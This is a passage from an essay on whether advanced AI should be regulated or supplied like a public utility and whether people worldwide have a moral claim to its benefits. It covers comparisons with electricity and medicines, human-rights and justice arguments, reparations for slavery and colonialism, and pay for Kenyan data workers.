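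This evidence is stronger for models slightly behind the best than for the best ones. The $1 billion estimate covers one training run, and a company that wants to stay in the lead has to keep paying for new ones. Imitators also need chips. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) now describe competition as fierce, but they still find economies of scale that may concentrate the market later. Regulating models as natural monopolies today would mean relying on a forecast that the market will become concentrated.

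The costs of applications are the least like those of a textbook utility, because a small firm can build one on someone else's model. The danger with applications is lock-in. A company can install its own assistant by default or bundle it with office software, and users find it hard to leave after years of storing files in it and getting used to it. But applications are also where universal service would matter most to ordinary people. A health worker needs a tool that works in her language and fits the clinic's records, and a guaranteed right to query a general model would not give her one.

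### Where the comparison breaks down

A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, but AI models differ in quality, so a promise of AI for everyone means little unless it specifies which models. A government could technically keep such a promise by providing a model that makes too many mistakes to be useful. However, Sharp and colleagues suggest that a good-enough tier may serve most basic needs, even if richer users keep an advantage.

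Any specification would also go out of date. A decades-old socket still delivers usable power, but according to the OECD, AI developers with the best combination of price and quality usually keep that position for only a few months. If the duty were to supply a named model, that model would soon be obsolete. The duty would therefore have to be based on what people need AI to do, and someone would have to keep revising it.

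A power company does not usually ask what its customers plug in, but AI companies routinely set rules on what their models can be used for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions on use. Some barred competitors or particular industries from using a model. A utility regulator would probably strike those down but allow a ban on writing malware.

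A model can also steer its users without their noticing, for example by recommending its maker's products or leaving out an inconvenient fact. People with few other sources of help are likely to rely on AI most, and so to be harmed most when it steers them badly or stops working.

AI is easier to share than electricity because models can be copied. Supplying a new town with electricity requires generating more power, but a developer can duplicate a model's weights for almost nothing. A public body with the computers to run a published model can therefore offer it without training its own. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) suggests that AI models should eventually pass into the public domain, as other protected works do. Models age so fast that the transfer would be worth little unless it happened much sooner than patents or copyrights expire.

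The most serious difference is that AI can teach people how to do harm, such as how to break into a bank. Electricity can kill, but supplying it doesn't give customers that kind of knowledge. A strict duty to serve every customer equally would rule out the vetting that Anthropic applies to Mythos, so a utility rule covering such a model would need a safety exception. Most of the dispute would then be about how broad that exception should be.

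Other technologies offer precedents for this problem.

| Comparison | What it captures | What it implies about access | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly every activity can use it | Serve everyone on equal terms | AI varies in quality and can be dangerous |
| Medicines | The same product can help or harm, and buyers cannot easily judge it | Test before sale, put riskier products behind a professional, and widen supply when lives depend on it | A medicine has a few approved uses; a general model has countless ones |
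| Nuclear technology | A few misuses could be catastrophic | Keep the dangerous part from most people and inspect those who have it | Inspectors can count nuclear material; anyone holding a model's weights can copy them |

The comparison with medicines supports a strong claim to access in emergencies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a drug is the only way to prevent great loss of life in an epidemic, the need for it usually overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. They add that few people yet depend on AI in that way, though this could change.

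Comparing AI to nuclear technology can support a bargain in which countries accept inspection in return for access to the technology for peaceful uses, but the Indian Express column *iMessage from Claude Mythos* treats the comparison as a reason to slow or refuse AI. It calls Mythos the "nuclear version of generative AI" and objects that a private company, building on public data and public networks, now decides who may use it.

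No single one of these comparisons fits AI as a whole. Help with a school essay is closer to electricity, advice on drug doses is closer to medicine, and the ability to break into hospital networks is closer to nuclear technology. The same model may offer all three, so developers try to restrict particular capabilities and leave the rest open.

### Proposals for regulated and public AI

Some proposals would leave AI in private hands and regulate it as a utility. Vipra and Korinek consider controls on prices and revenue, service standards, and duties to provide access without discrimination, similar to those in electricity law. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman base their case on concentration within and across the layers of the industry. Their remedies, as Goldstein and Salib describe them, also include public competitors and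 cooperative governance in which users receive the profits.

Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to controls on price and quality. They argue that these controls suit a service whose future form is clear, but even leading researchers disagree about where AI is heading. A regulator who chose one standard could hold back everyone, while competing firms can try many different approaches. Temporary profits also reward the firms that move first, and imitators soon compete those profits away. They add that the remedies conflict, since utility regulation accepts a single supplier and a public competitor is meant to create another.

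Regulation can also remain after the reason for it has gone. Rules that made sense when American railways had a natural monopoly could protect them from competition once lorries arrived. But waiting is also risky. The OECD warns that once a few firms are entrenched, governments find it hard to dislodge them. It recommends watching the market closely, making systems work together and scrutinising the acquisitions and partnerships that lock users in. These measures make it easier to leave a supplier, and they don't require anyone to predict what the best model will look like.

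Other proposals would have the state supply AI itself. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public option competing with private services, a national agency like a health service, or libraries where people choose among several models and get help using them.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* describes how a public AI utility might run. People can share a model freely, but the computing and energy behind it are scarce, so the utility would budget its capacity, give some uses priority and publish its accounts. It would also set prices to prevent richer users from buying good service while everyone else's got worse. These measures address the congestion problem Frischmann describes. A utility might put a hospital's queries ahead of someone's holiday pictures, but officials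 would then be deciding whose use matters most.

Cost is one objection to public AI. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state laboratory could win the competition to build the most advanced models when Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million to join it. They also argue that public money might replace private investment, although they would support a public project with a goal that companies neglect. The cost objection has little force against a public service that only runs and adapts existing open models.

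State control is a harder objection to answer. A government that runs its citizens' main AI service could record what they ask, shape the answers on political subjects or cut off its critics. Private supply does not remove this danger, as the American order against foreign users in June 2026 showed, but a single national agency would make it worse. The library model is safer because people could choose among models from different developers, and a public option is safer as long as private alternatives remain. A public service that rents all its computing from one company can also become dependent on that company, and taxpayers would then be paying for the lock-in.

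The rural cooperatives were less centralised, because the state lent the money but the users owned the supplier. Universities or clinics could similarly borrow together to buy computers and run open models on them. A ministry or a distant company could not then easily withdraw the service, although the group would still need chips, skilled staff and developers willing to publish good models.

### Duties that do not depend on the full comparison

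Of the traditional utility duties, price control has the weakest case for being applied to advanced AI. The case depends on a monopoly, which does not yet exist in the market for models, and prices there have been falling quickly. It would become stronger if the number of serious competitors fell, or if they all needed more than a year or two to imitate the leaders.

The case for non-discrimination applies whenever a supplier's refusal can seriously harm a customer who has no good substitute, even if the supplier is not a natural monopoly. Some buyers of chips and cloud computing are in that position now, and banks and software firms probably are too when only one company has a model that finds certain flaws. Such suppliers should publish their conditions and apply them equally to competitors and partners. They may still refuse people for safety reasons, but they should have to say what the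 danger is and let the applicant respond.

A supplier has a duty of continuity to those who depend on its service. A clinic or school that has built its work around an AI model needs notice before the supplier withdraws or substantially changes it, and a practical way to move its records elsewhere. An exception for emergencies would let a developer shut down a dangerous capability at once.

The principle of universal service still applies to AI, mainly as a duty of governments. They are the ones who can finance power lines and connections. If a government makes AI the normal way to get a benefit or permit, it should also either provide an adequate tool to everyone who needs one or keep a way to apply without AI. Neither duty entitles anyone to the most capable model.

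## Does everyone have a moral claim to benefit from advanced AI?

A government's duty to provide a service usually covers the people who live under it. Most people live in countries where nobody builds advanced AI, so any claim they have on its developers must be based on something other than shared citizenship. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone has such a claim, and they begin their argument with two inventions.

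In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors began using forceps only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free after its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the belt in 1959. It has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

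Few readers will side with the Chamberlens, but both inventions were cheap to copy and hard to misuse, which is not true of all AI. The mothers also needed a surgeon who had forceps, and owning a pair themselves would not have helped them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. They call this the Central Claim. They count a technology as advanced only if it profoundly affects many aspects of life and could create enormous value if distributed and used well. The claim may not cover AI if AI turns out to lack either property. It is also *pro tanto*, meaning it counts in favour of sharing but other considerations can outweigh it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the duties he defends would apply to his own employer.

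The five arguments for the claim start from different premises, and a reader who rejects one of them may still accept another.

### Human rights and the right to share in science

Everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, shelter and schooling. If people cannot secure these things without a certain technology, their right gives them a claim to the technology or to what it produces. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave out disputed rights, such as paid holidays, so that their argument rests only on premises most people accept.

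Few uses of AI pass this test today, because people can usually meet the same need in another way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore propose a looser test, which a technology passes if it is the best feasible way to secure a right. Mobile phones, for example, helped people in poor countries earn, learn and get help in emergencies, without the conditions that donors attach to aid or the decades that institutional reform can take. Technology may also expand what people have a right to. If AI makes better health care achievable for everyone, people may come to have a right to it.

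The looser test is reasonable, but each tool has to pass it separately. If a district could save more lives by spending the money for an AI tool on nurses or vaccines, its residents' right to health supports spending it on those instead. The Ghanaian mathematics tutor probably passes, but nobody has made the comparison for most AI tools.

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made a similar right binding on the states that join it. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, writes that the Article 27 right has received less interpretive attention than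 almost any other in the Declaration. The committee that interprets the treaty issued no guidance on the right until April 2020.

*General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, defines the benefits of science broadly, to include scientific knowledge itself, products such as vaccines, and the help science gives people in becoming critical citizens. It says states should ensure equal access to the applications of science, particularly where other rights depend on them. It also makes quality part of the right, defined as the "most advanced, up-to-date and generally accepted" science available. This is weak support for a right to the strongest AI model, because the same paragraph makes regulation and certification part of quality. The core duty, which states must meet first, covers only applications that are critical to health and other economic,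 social and cultural rights.

A state may limit the right to science by law to promote the general welfare, provided that it chooses the least restrictive measure that would work and that the burden does not outweigh the benefit. The committee also accepts precautions against serious and irreversible harm before the science is certain. Yu traces this caution to the right's drafters, who had just seen how Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union abused science. He concludes that the right can both enable and constrain the development of generative AI, and he warns against treating human rights as if they automatically override all other considerations. A government could therefore block a dangerous model without violating the right, but it would have to show why a milder measure would not work.

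It is harder to say who must provide the benefits. Human rights law places the duty mainly on states. The UN committee wants the benefits of science shared with developing countries, and requires states to regulate what the multinational companies under their control do abroad. A June 2026 report by the UN's human rights chief also focuses on states' obligations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. It is less clear whether a company such as Anthropic owes anything directly.

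Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that companies have duties on either of the main philosophical views. Some philosophers think the duty falls first on states, but that when states fail, it passes to whoever is best able to help, which may be the company that controls a useful technology. Others think everyone has the duty from the start, and that a company may choose how to fulfil it but should do at least its fair share, and sometimes more when others do nothing.

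This refutes the excuse that human rights concern only governments. But it does not establish which company or rich state a clinic in Malawi may hold responsible, since dozens could help. Until a law or an agreement assigns the task, each can say that another should do it.

Even when the duty is assigned to someone, the claim ends once people's basic needs are met, so a German with secure housing, good health care and good schools has no claim of this kind to a share in AI's gains. The right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986, might go further, because it entitles everyone to take part in and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. But Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues note in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) that this right has historically been more contested than the rights to culture and science.

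### Beneficence and its cost

Duties of beneficence, or doing good to others, go beyond a decent minimum. The strictest version is act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever produces the best overall result. It implies that developers act wrongly if they keep AI's gains for a few when they could spread them widely, even if nobody is destitute. Many people reject the theory, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer the weaker premise that someone who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it.

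The obvious objection is that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, and that the gain could be vast. But the same reasoning would require well-off people to give away nearly everything, because almost any sum they could give is small relative to a child's life. Critics make the same complaint about act consequentialism, and the weaker premise was an attempt to avoid it.

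A better reply is that building a model costs far more than using it to answer one more question. Few people in Rwanda can afford a $20 subscription. If a $2 plan covered its running costs, a developer could offer it to Rwandans and lose few full-price sales. Investors who knew this in advance could still expect their return, because customers in rich countries would keep paying full price. Beneficence is therefore a good reason to charge low prices in poor countries, but a much weaker reason to give AI away in the markets that pay for the research.

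A duty to do good is also different from a claim. People who ought to give to charity may choose which charity, and no particular person can complain of being passed over. So beneficence gives developers a reason to share widely, but it does not show that each person has a claim against them, as the Central Claim requires. Beneficence also takes harms into account, so if releasing a model would foreseeably do more harm than good, the developer should hold it back on the same principle.

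### The luck of birthplace

A child born in Sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. In countries that produce less than $1,000 per person a year, it is almost impossible to earn a rich country's average income, however hard someone works. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument draws on luck egalitarianism, which objects to inequalities that people did not choose. On this view, fortunate people share a responsibility to make things fairer. Access to general-purpose technologies has strongly influenced which countries grew rich, so sharing the gains from AI is one way to meet that responsibility.

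Philosophers have made a similar point against Rawls, who applied his difference principle only within a state. Citizenship is inherited, like the privileges that liberals reject at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* describes how critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge concluded that Rawls should have condemned inequality between countries too.

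Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend using technology to offset the disadvantages of birthplace, even though money could do the same, because rich countries are not transferring the money and technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time. This justifies using AI only as long as it works better than any alternative people will actually adopt. If a cash payment from AI profits would help the recipients more than a free chatbot, the argument supports paying the cash.

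A deeper objection is that unfairness need not create a duty. When an earthquake destroys one town and spares the next, the people in the spared town have wronged nobody. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, thought that people can be forced to help others only on much narrower grounds, such as having wronged them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no decisive answer. They appeal to the importance of fairness in ordinary moral life, then look for further grounds that do not depend on luck. Most people would say that the spared town should help, but many of them would call that kindness, which brings the argument back to beneficence. The argument from birthplace is therefore convincing mainly to those who already think unequal starts in life are unjust.

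### The shared stock of knowledge

Another argument is that developers owe a debt for what they have taken from other people. Modern AI draws on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded research and centuries of writing, an inheritance that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. They describe science as a practice that many generations have kept up for the common good, under a norm that those who draw on shared knowledge should add to it, normally by publishing their discoveries. They accept limits on publishing dangerous discoveries, and suggest that developers can repay the debt with useful tools and services.

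Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that people have a claim to benefit from AI because of what they contribute to it now. AI depends on miners, teachers, power grids, taxpayers and everyone whose writing became training data. On their view, people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back, and those who contribute more should get more. Wages and taxes partly repay these contributions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that they repay everyone fairly.

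Nozick denied that receiving a benefit obliges anyone to give something in return. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting a day's entertainment. A resident who has enjoyed listening does not owe them a day of broadcasting, because he never asked for the entertainment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike passive listeners, gathered public knowledge on an industrial scale and made a commercial product from it. They resemble a resident who records the broadcasts and sells the recordings. Nozick's example does not show that such a resident owes nothing, so the reply succeeds.

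The argument that people should share in the benefits because they contributed to AI still doesn't give everyone a claim. Bakers and novelists also profit from knowledge that others left behind, so AI companies differ from them mainly in how much they took and how much they earn. More seriously, the argument favors people who contributed more. A subsistence farmer whose language has little digital text has added almost nothing to the training data, so she would have a weaker claim than a prolific English-language blogger, although she needs the benefits more.

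Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to share with everyone. That is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it does not show that the farmer contributed. They mention that her claim could also rest on the idea that the earth's natural resources belong to everyone in common, which would entitle her to a return on the minerals in every data centre. But common ownership of the earth is a much more disputed premise than fair payment for contributions.

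### What inventors may keep

Some people think the rewards belong only to the developers, who did the hardest part of the work, and their investors, who took the risk. Article 27 also protects authors' "moral and material interests" in what they produce. But the UN committee distinguishes that human right from most intellectual property rights, so a company cannot use it to defend everything it owns under patent or copyright law.

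Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others. They reject only an exclusive right to benefit, which they think is hard to justify even on libertarian grounds. Libertarians usually start from each person's ownership of their own body and labour. Owning an invention goes further, because it requires everyone else not to copy it. It is unclear how one person's work could impose that duty on billions of people who never agreed to it, especially if some of them helped with the work.

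The reply rebuts a claim to an exclusive right, but a developer need not make that claim. It can point out that the world already benefits from free chatbots, cheaper services and published research. The dispute is then about how much more the developer owes, which the five arguments do not settle.

Inventors also have a practical case, since fewer people would build new technology without the prospect of profit. The UN committee agrees that patents encourage research, but adds that they steer it towards profitable problems and can make the results too expensive for poor people. It requires states to prevent unreasonable prices from cutting large groups off from essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. The same reasoning would apply to AI tutors if they replaced schoolbooks.

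### Justice beyond the state

The fifth argument is about the rules of the world economy. Principles of justice apply within a society because its members cooperate, its laws coerce them, and its institutions shape their lives whether they agree or not. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, the global economy now has the same features. It links people through trade, punishes those who break its rules, and affects everyone. It should therefore meet standards of justice too, and it plainly does not, since about 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted.

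Gabriel and Kasirzadeh blame inequality between rich and poor countries partly on current rules, such as trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and expose those in poor ones to competition. On this view, AI developers share responsibility for improving the system because they profit from it and control technology that could improve it. Past wrongs such as colonial rule may be grounds for a separate claim.

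The American philosopher Thomas Nagel denies that a global economy creates duties of equality. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that, without a world sovereign, bargaining and humanitarian concern govern relations between countries. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that, for Nagel, people owe each other equality only when they are jointly subject to a coercive authority, which at present only states have. International institutions do not qualify, because individuals have not authorised them and they do not rule in the name of a global citizenry. Other philosophers also confine egalitarian justice to the state, but because citizens jointly provide each other with special benefits.

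Nagel thinks that people owe foreigners something. He calls his kind of view political, as opposed to cosmopolitan, and it holds that human rights apply to everyone, according to Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018). He also accepts a minimal duty of concern for anyone facing starvation or early death from easily preventable disease. He could therefore support sending an AI tool that prevents such deaths while denying that justice entitles the recipients to a share of the developer's profits.

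*The World State and Distributive Justice* argues in reply that global justice does not need a world state, since existing states could carry it out through agreements and international organisations. This answers the worry that nobody could enforce global justice, but it does not address Nagel's claim about who owes equality to whom.

Nagel's condition that an authority must rule in people's name is easier to challenge. It implies that an authority which controls people without consulting them owes them less than one that gives them a vote. The American order of June 2026 determined which models foreigners could use, and people abroad had no say in it. It would be strange if their lack of a say released the US government from treating them fairly. Nagel could rightly answer that one order gives a government far less control over foreigners than a state has over its own citizens. The objection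 therefore establishes some duties of fairness towards outsiders, but not a duty of equality.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the present world economy fails even on weaker accounts of global justice, which require only that everyone have enough, so their argument does not depend on a demand for equality. Nagel's objection does little to weaken such a modest claim, but it remains a serious problem for anyone who infers from world trade that a Kenyan and a Californian should have equal shares in the gains from AI.

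### From a claim to benefit to a claim to use

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their claim "mechanism agnostic", meaning that it does not specify how people should benefit. Using AI personally, receiving a service from a clinic that uses it, or getting a share of the money AI makes could each satisfy the claim.

A claim to benefit from advanced AI supports a claim to use the strongest model only if a person cannot get the benefit, or anything close to it, in another way. Even then, danger to others might outweigh the claim. Most everyday uses do not meet this condition. A pupil learning fractions, for example, needs a good tutor, and a cheaper model can be one. The banks that wanted Mythos in the spring of 2026 had a stronger case, but a security firm could have met much of their need by running the model for them.

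*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* argues for access partly on the ground that AI learned from knowledge the public produced. It compares AI with the public library and argues that selling the results only to those who can pay would privatise a public good. But contributing to something does not usually give people a right to use it. People who lend money to a bakery, for example, can demand repayment but not use of the ovens. Libraries lend books because people benefit from a book by reading it, but people can benefit from AI in many ways besides using it themselves.

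The paper's appeal to equal opportunity is stronger. Someone who can afford a premium AI service may outperform a rival who has studied for years. A weaker model may be of little help to that rival, just as a free chatbot would not protect a tenant from a landlord's agents. This supports a claim to a model as good as one's competitors have, but not necessarily to the strongest model, because a rule that kept the strongest model from both sides would also treat them equally.

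Researchers may have the best claim. The UN committee holds that the right to science includes taking part in science as well as receiving its products. *What could a human right to participate in science be?* (2026) links the right to take part with contributive justice, the idea that it is unjust if some people lack the opportunity to contribute to the well-being of others. If work in some field came to depend on the strongest models, a capable scientist in Lagos without one could no longer contribute, and neither money nor finished medicines would make up for that. She would have a claim to use the model in her research, and supervised access could often satisfy it.

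*The Right to AI* (2025) proposes that everyone affected by AI is entitled to shape and govern it. This is a claim to control over AI, and granting it would not settle who may use which model.

### Does justice require access itself?

The capabilities approach looks more promising for anyone who thinks justice requires access. It distinguishes functionings from capabilities. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) defines functionings as achievements, the things a person may value doing or being, such as being healthy. Capabilities are the real opportunities to achieve them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a just society must secure for all its members, including life, bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment.

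Buccella (2022), in *"AI for all" is a matter of social justice*, builds an argument for access on this list. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A society is just only if it grants every member the central capabilities.
2. To grant a capability, it must give people access to whatever that capability depends on.
3. AI has changed some capabilities so deeply that they now depend on it.
4. A just society must therefore give every member access to AI.

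Buccella imagines an alien who settles in a city where bicycles are the only means of transport. The alien needs practical access (being able to own, rent or borrow a bicycle) and intellectual access (being able to learn how bicycles work). The city must offer both to everyone, but it may not force anyone to ride or penalise those who decline.

The third step is the weak one, because the alien has no other way to travel, while people can still do most of the things on Nussbaum's list without AI. Buccella gives examples of what AI has changed, including disaster prediction, medical diagnosis and dating apps, but admits she has no principled test for when a capability has been transformed. In several of these cases, AI helps people who never use it. For example, a family warned by a forecasting agency that uses AI can escape a flood without using AI itself.

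Buccella partly allows for this, because she thinks a public authority can hold the necessary tools and knowledge on people's behalf. She describes a patient from an ethnic minority whose doctor recommends a treatment on the advice of an AI system. The system may have learned from biased medical data, so the patient needs a real chance to refuse. An authority that understands such systems can protect that chance without requiring every patient to understand them.

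But if an authority's access can substitute for the patient's, Buccella's conclusion is close to a claim to benefit from AI. Her argument establishes a claim to personal access only where people cannot do something important without using AI themselves, such as filing a tax return when the tax office requires an AI agent. Even then, a model adequate for the task would satisfy the claim.

Buccella's insistence on the freedom to opt out is more persuasive. A capability is a freedom, so a government that made people use AI to get health care would take a freedom from them, even if the AI were excellent and cost them nothing. Yu reports that Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, similarly considers the right not to participate an important part of the right to science.

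The same approach can also count against AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) argues that AI makes it harder for people worldwide to reach the threshold levels of capability that a dignified life requires. It cites burdens on low- and middle-income countries, including environmental damage from mining, low wages and trauma among some AI workers. A free chatbot account would do little for a worker traumatised by her job, who needs treatment and safer conditions.

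## Does past injustice strengthen the claims of poorer countries?

A worker traumatised by labelling violent images would still have a complaint about how she was treated if she later became rich. Some governments make similar complaints on behalf of whole peoples. In June 2026, leaders and officials meeting in Ghana called for better access to AI as one way to close development gaps left by slavery and colonialism. Their *Accra Next Steps Commitments on Reparatory Justice* (2026) also cover apologies, compensation, debt relief and a possible global reparations fund.

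Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list historical injustice as a possible further ground for everyone's claim to benefit from AI but do not develop the argument. It can take three forms, which differ in who owes whom.

| Claim | Who has it | Who owes | The wrong | The usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Peoples and countries that slavery or colonial rule held back | The states and institutions responsible | Enslavement, seizure of land, bans on industry | Apology, compensation, return of property, help in building industries |
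| Payment for contributions | Data workers, miners, people whose data developers used | AI companies, their contractors and mineral buyers | Exploitative pay, unsafe work, taking without consent | Back pay, medical treatment, royalties |
| Return of gains | Victims of a wrong | People, firms and countries that profited from it without committing it | The original wrong, and keeping its proceeds | Handing over some or all of the gain |

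### The comparison with colonialism

The idea that AI follows colonial patterns comes largely from three works. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies take data from everyday life much as empires took land, treating it as free for the taking. Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argued that AI imported from the West is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac pointed to practices such as sending low-paid labelling work abroad and testing new systems in countries with weak legal protections.

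Couldry and Mejias's argument applies equally to people in London and Nairobi whose posts train a model, so it does little to strengthen the claims of poorer countries in particular. The other two works are more specific about who loses. But a practice can resemble colonialism without creating a debt, because a debt requires a particular wrong and someone answerable for it.

### Repair for slavery and colonial rule

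The states of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) connect colonial rule to technology most directly. In their 2014 reparations plan, they say that European governments kept the region exporting raw materials while Europe industrialised, and they quote a British slogan, "not a nail is to be made in the colonies". They add that about 70% of black people in British colonies were still functionally illiterate in the 1960s, and they therefore ask Europe for technology transfer. Their renewed plan keeps that demand alongside debt relief and financial compensation, as Nelson (2026) reported in *It's not just about the money*.

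There is some evidence that these wrongs still limit development. The economist Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries from which slave traders took the most people, relative to land area, tended to be the poorest in 2000. His finding does not measure how much of today's gap in AI the slave trades caused, since wars, later governments and geography also matter.

In March 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 123 to 3, with 52 abstentions, for a nonbinding resolution calling for reparations, according to WSOC-TV's *UN calls for reparations to remedy the 'historical wrongs'*. The United States voted against it. Its representative denied any legal right to reparations for acts that international law allowed at the time, according to TAG24's *UN adopts resolution deeming trafficking of enslaved Africans "gravest crime against humanity"*. In August, the UN's committee on racial discrimination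 instead derived duties from a binding 1965 convention, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN committee says countries must consider reparations for slave trade*. On that view, the law of the 1700s matters much less, because the duty comes from a modern treaty.

The American objection also doesn't refute the moral claim, because an act can be lawful and still gravely wrong. European governments themselves accepted that ending slavery called for compensation, but CARICOM points out that they paid it to slave owners for their lost property and gave nothing to the enslaved people.

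### Do old claims expire?

The American representative also objected to moving resources to people "distantly related to the historical victims". The non-identity problem in philosophy is a version of this objection that is harder to answer. Each person exists only because their parents conceived a child at a particular moment. Without the slave trade, almost no Jamaican alive today would have been born, so it is difficult to claim that the trade made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

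The best reply is that the wrong continued after slavery ended. The people freed in the 1830s had a claim to compensation. A child born to them in 1840 grew up poorer because her parents had still not received it, and that loss came after her birth. Her own children could say the same, so each generation's complaint is about a failure to pay during its own lifetime. A weakness of this reply is that the sum owed becomes harder to work out as later choices and events also affect how each generation lives.

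The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks changed circumstances can cancel an old claim altogether. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, he restates his view that a situation that began unjustly may later match what justice requires. In an example from his earlier work, one group forces its way into using another's waterhole. A drought then dries up the other waterholes, and justice would now require the owners to share theirs. It would therefore be wrong to expel the intruders, even though they were wrong to force their way in.

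Waldron adds that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, and that entitlements weaken with time. The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson replies that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples are ongoing as well as historic, so changed circumstances do not remove the need to face them (quoted in Turtle Talk, *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"*, 2011).

Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, replies that restitution returns what was taken, while reparation makes up for the wrong of taking it. A drought may end the owners' exclusive right to the waterhole without excusing the intruders from making amends. This reply matters more for AI because colonial powers never took AI from anyone, so a claim to AI can only be a claim to reparation. If Harrison is right, changed circumstances may affect the form reparation should take but do not remove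 the obligation to make it.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò avoids most of these difficulties in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022). He treats slavery and colonialism as a single system that distributed advantages and disadvantages around the world, and reparation as building a just order to replace it. He argues that people and institutions that inherited more of the advantages should bear more of the burden. Nobody has to calculate what Jamaica would have been like without slavery, or show that a particular Jamaican would have been better off.

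But if the aim is a just world, a poor country that was never a colony seems to have as strong a claim to the benefits as a former colony. Táíwò's argument then resembles the argument based on the unjust rules of today's world economy. History still explains how the inequality arose and who should pay to correct it, but it matters less in deciding who should benefit.

### Payment for data work

Data workers' claims to payment avoid the non-identity problem because the workers are alive and many know whom they worked for. They label images, check which answers users prefer and filter out violent or abusive material for AI companies. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 such workers in Kenya. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and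 about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Sixty of them saw graphic content every day, and workers with more exposure did not earn more.

The survey went out through a channel run by a workers' collective, which may attract people with grievances, so the results may not be typical of Kenyan data workers. Still, 79 of the 134 respondents said they had worked directly for a major technology company, including 51 for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. If they are right, those companies cannot put all the blame on contractors. Other workers would find it harder to say who owes them. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who do small tasks on platforms such as Appen and Microworkers, which treat them as independent "work providers".

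Low pay does not necessarily wrong workers. The workers accepted these jobs, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that data work brings income to places with few formal jobs. They also cite an unemployment rate of 67% among young Kenyans, which leaves workers little power to bargain. Many philosophers would call it exploitation to pay people as little as their desperation allows, even if they are better off with the job than without one. The complaint about graphic content is stronger because the damage to moderators' mental health is well documented and employers can foresee it.

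Members of a content moderators' union who worked with Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues (2025) on *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* demand professional and social recognition as well as money. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) similarly treats recognition as part of reparation, alongside concrete relief and direct support.

These claims belong to the workers, not their countries. If OpenAI gave the Kenyan government free use of its models, a moderator with nightmares would still lack treatment and fair pay. Kenyan data workers therefore have strong claims against particular companies, but those claims add little to Kenya's own claim to AI access.

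### Payment for data and minerals

Developers have no realistic way to trace who contributed the text they collect from the web, but companies and researchers increasingly commission training data. For one dataset, Ego4D, 923 people in 74 places recorded 3,670 hours of video from their own point of view. Whoever commissions such recordings knows who made them and could pay those people royalties.

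Paying people by how much data they supplied would do little for poorer countries. Wilson and colleagues found that English made up 57% by volume of the text data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, although only 18% of the world's people speak it.

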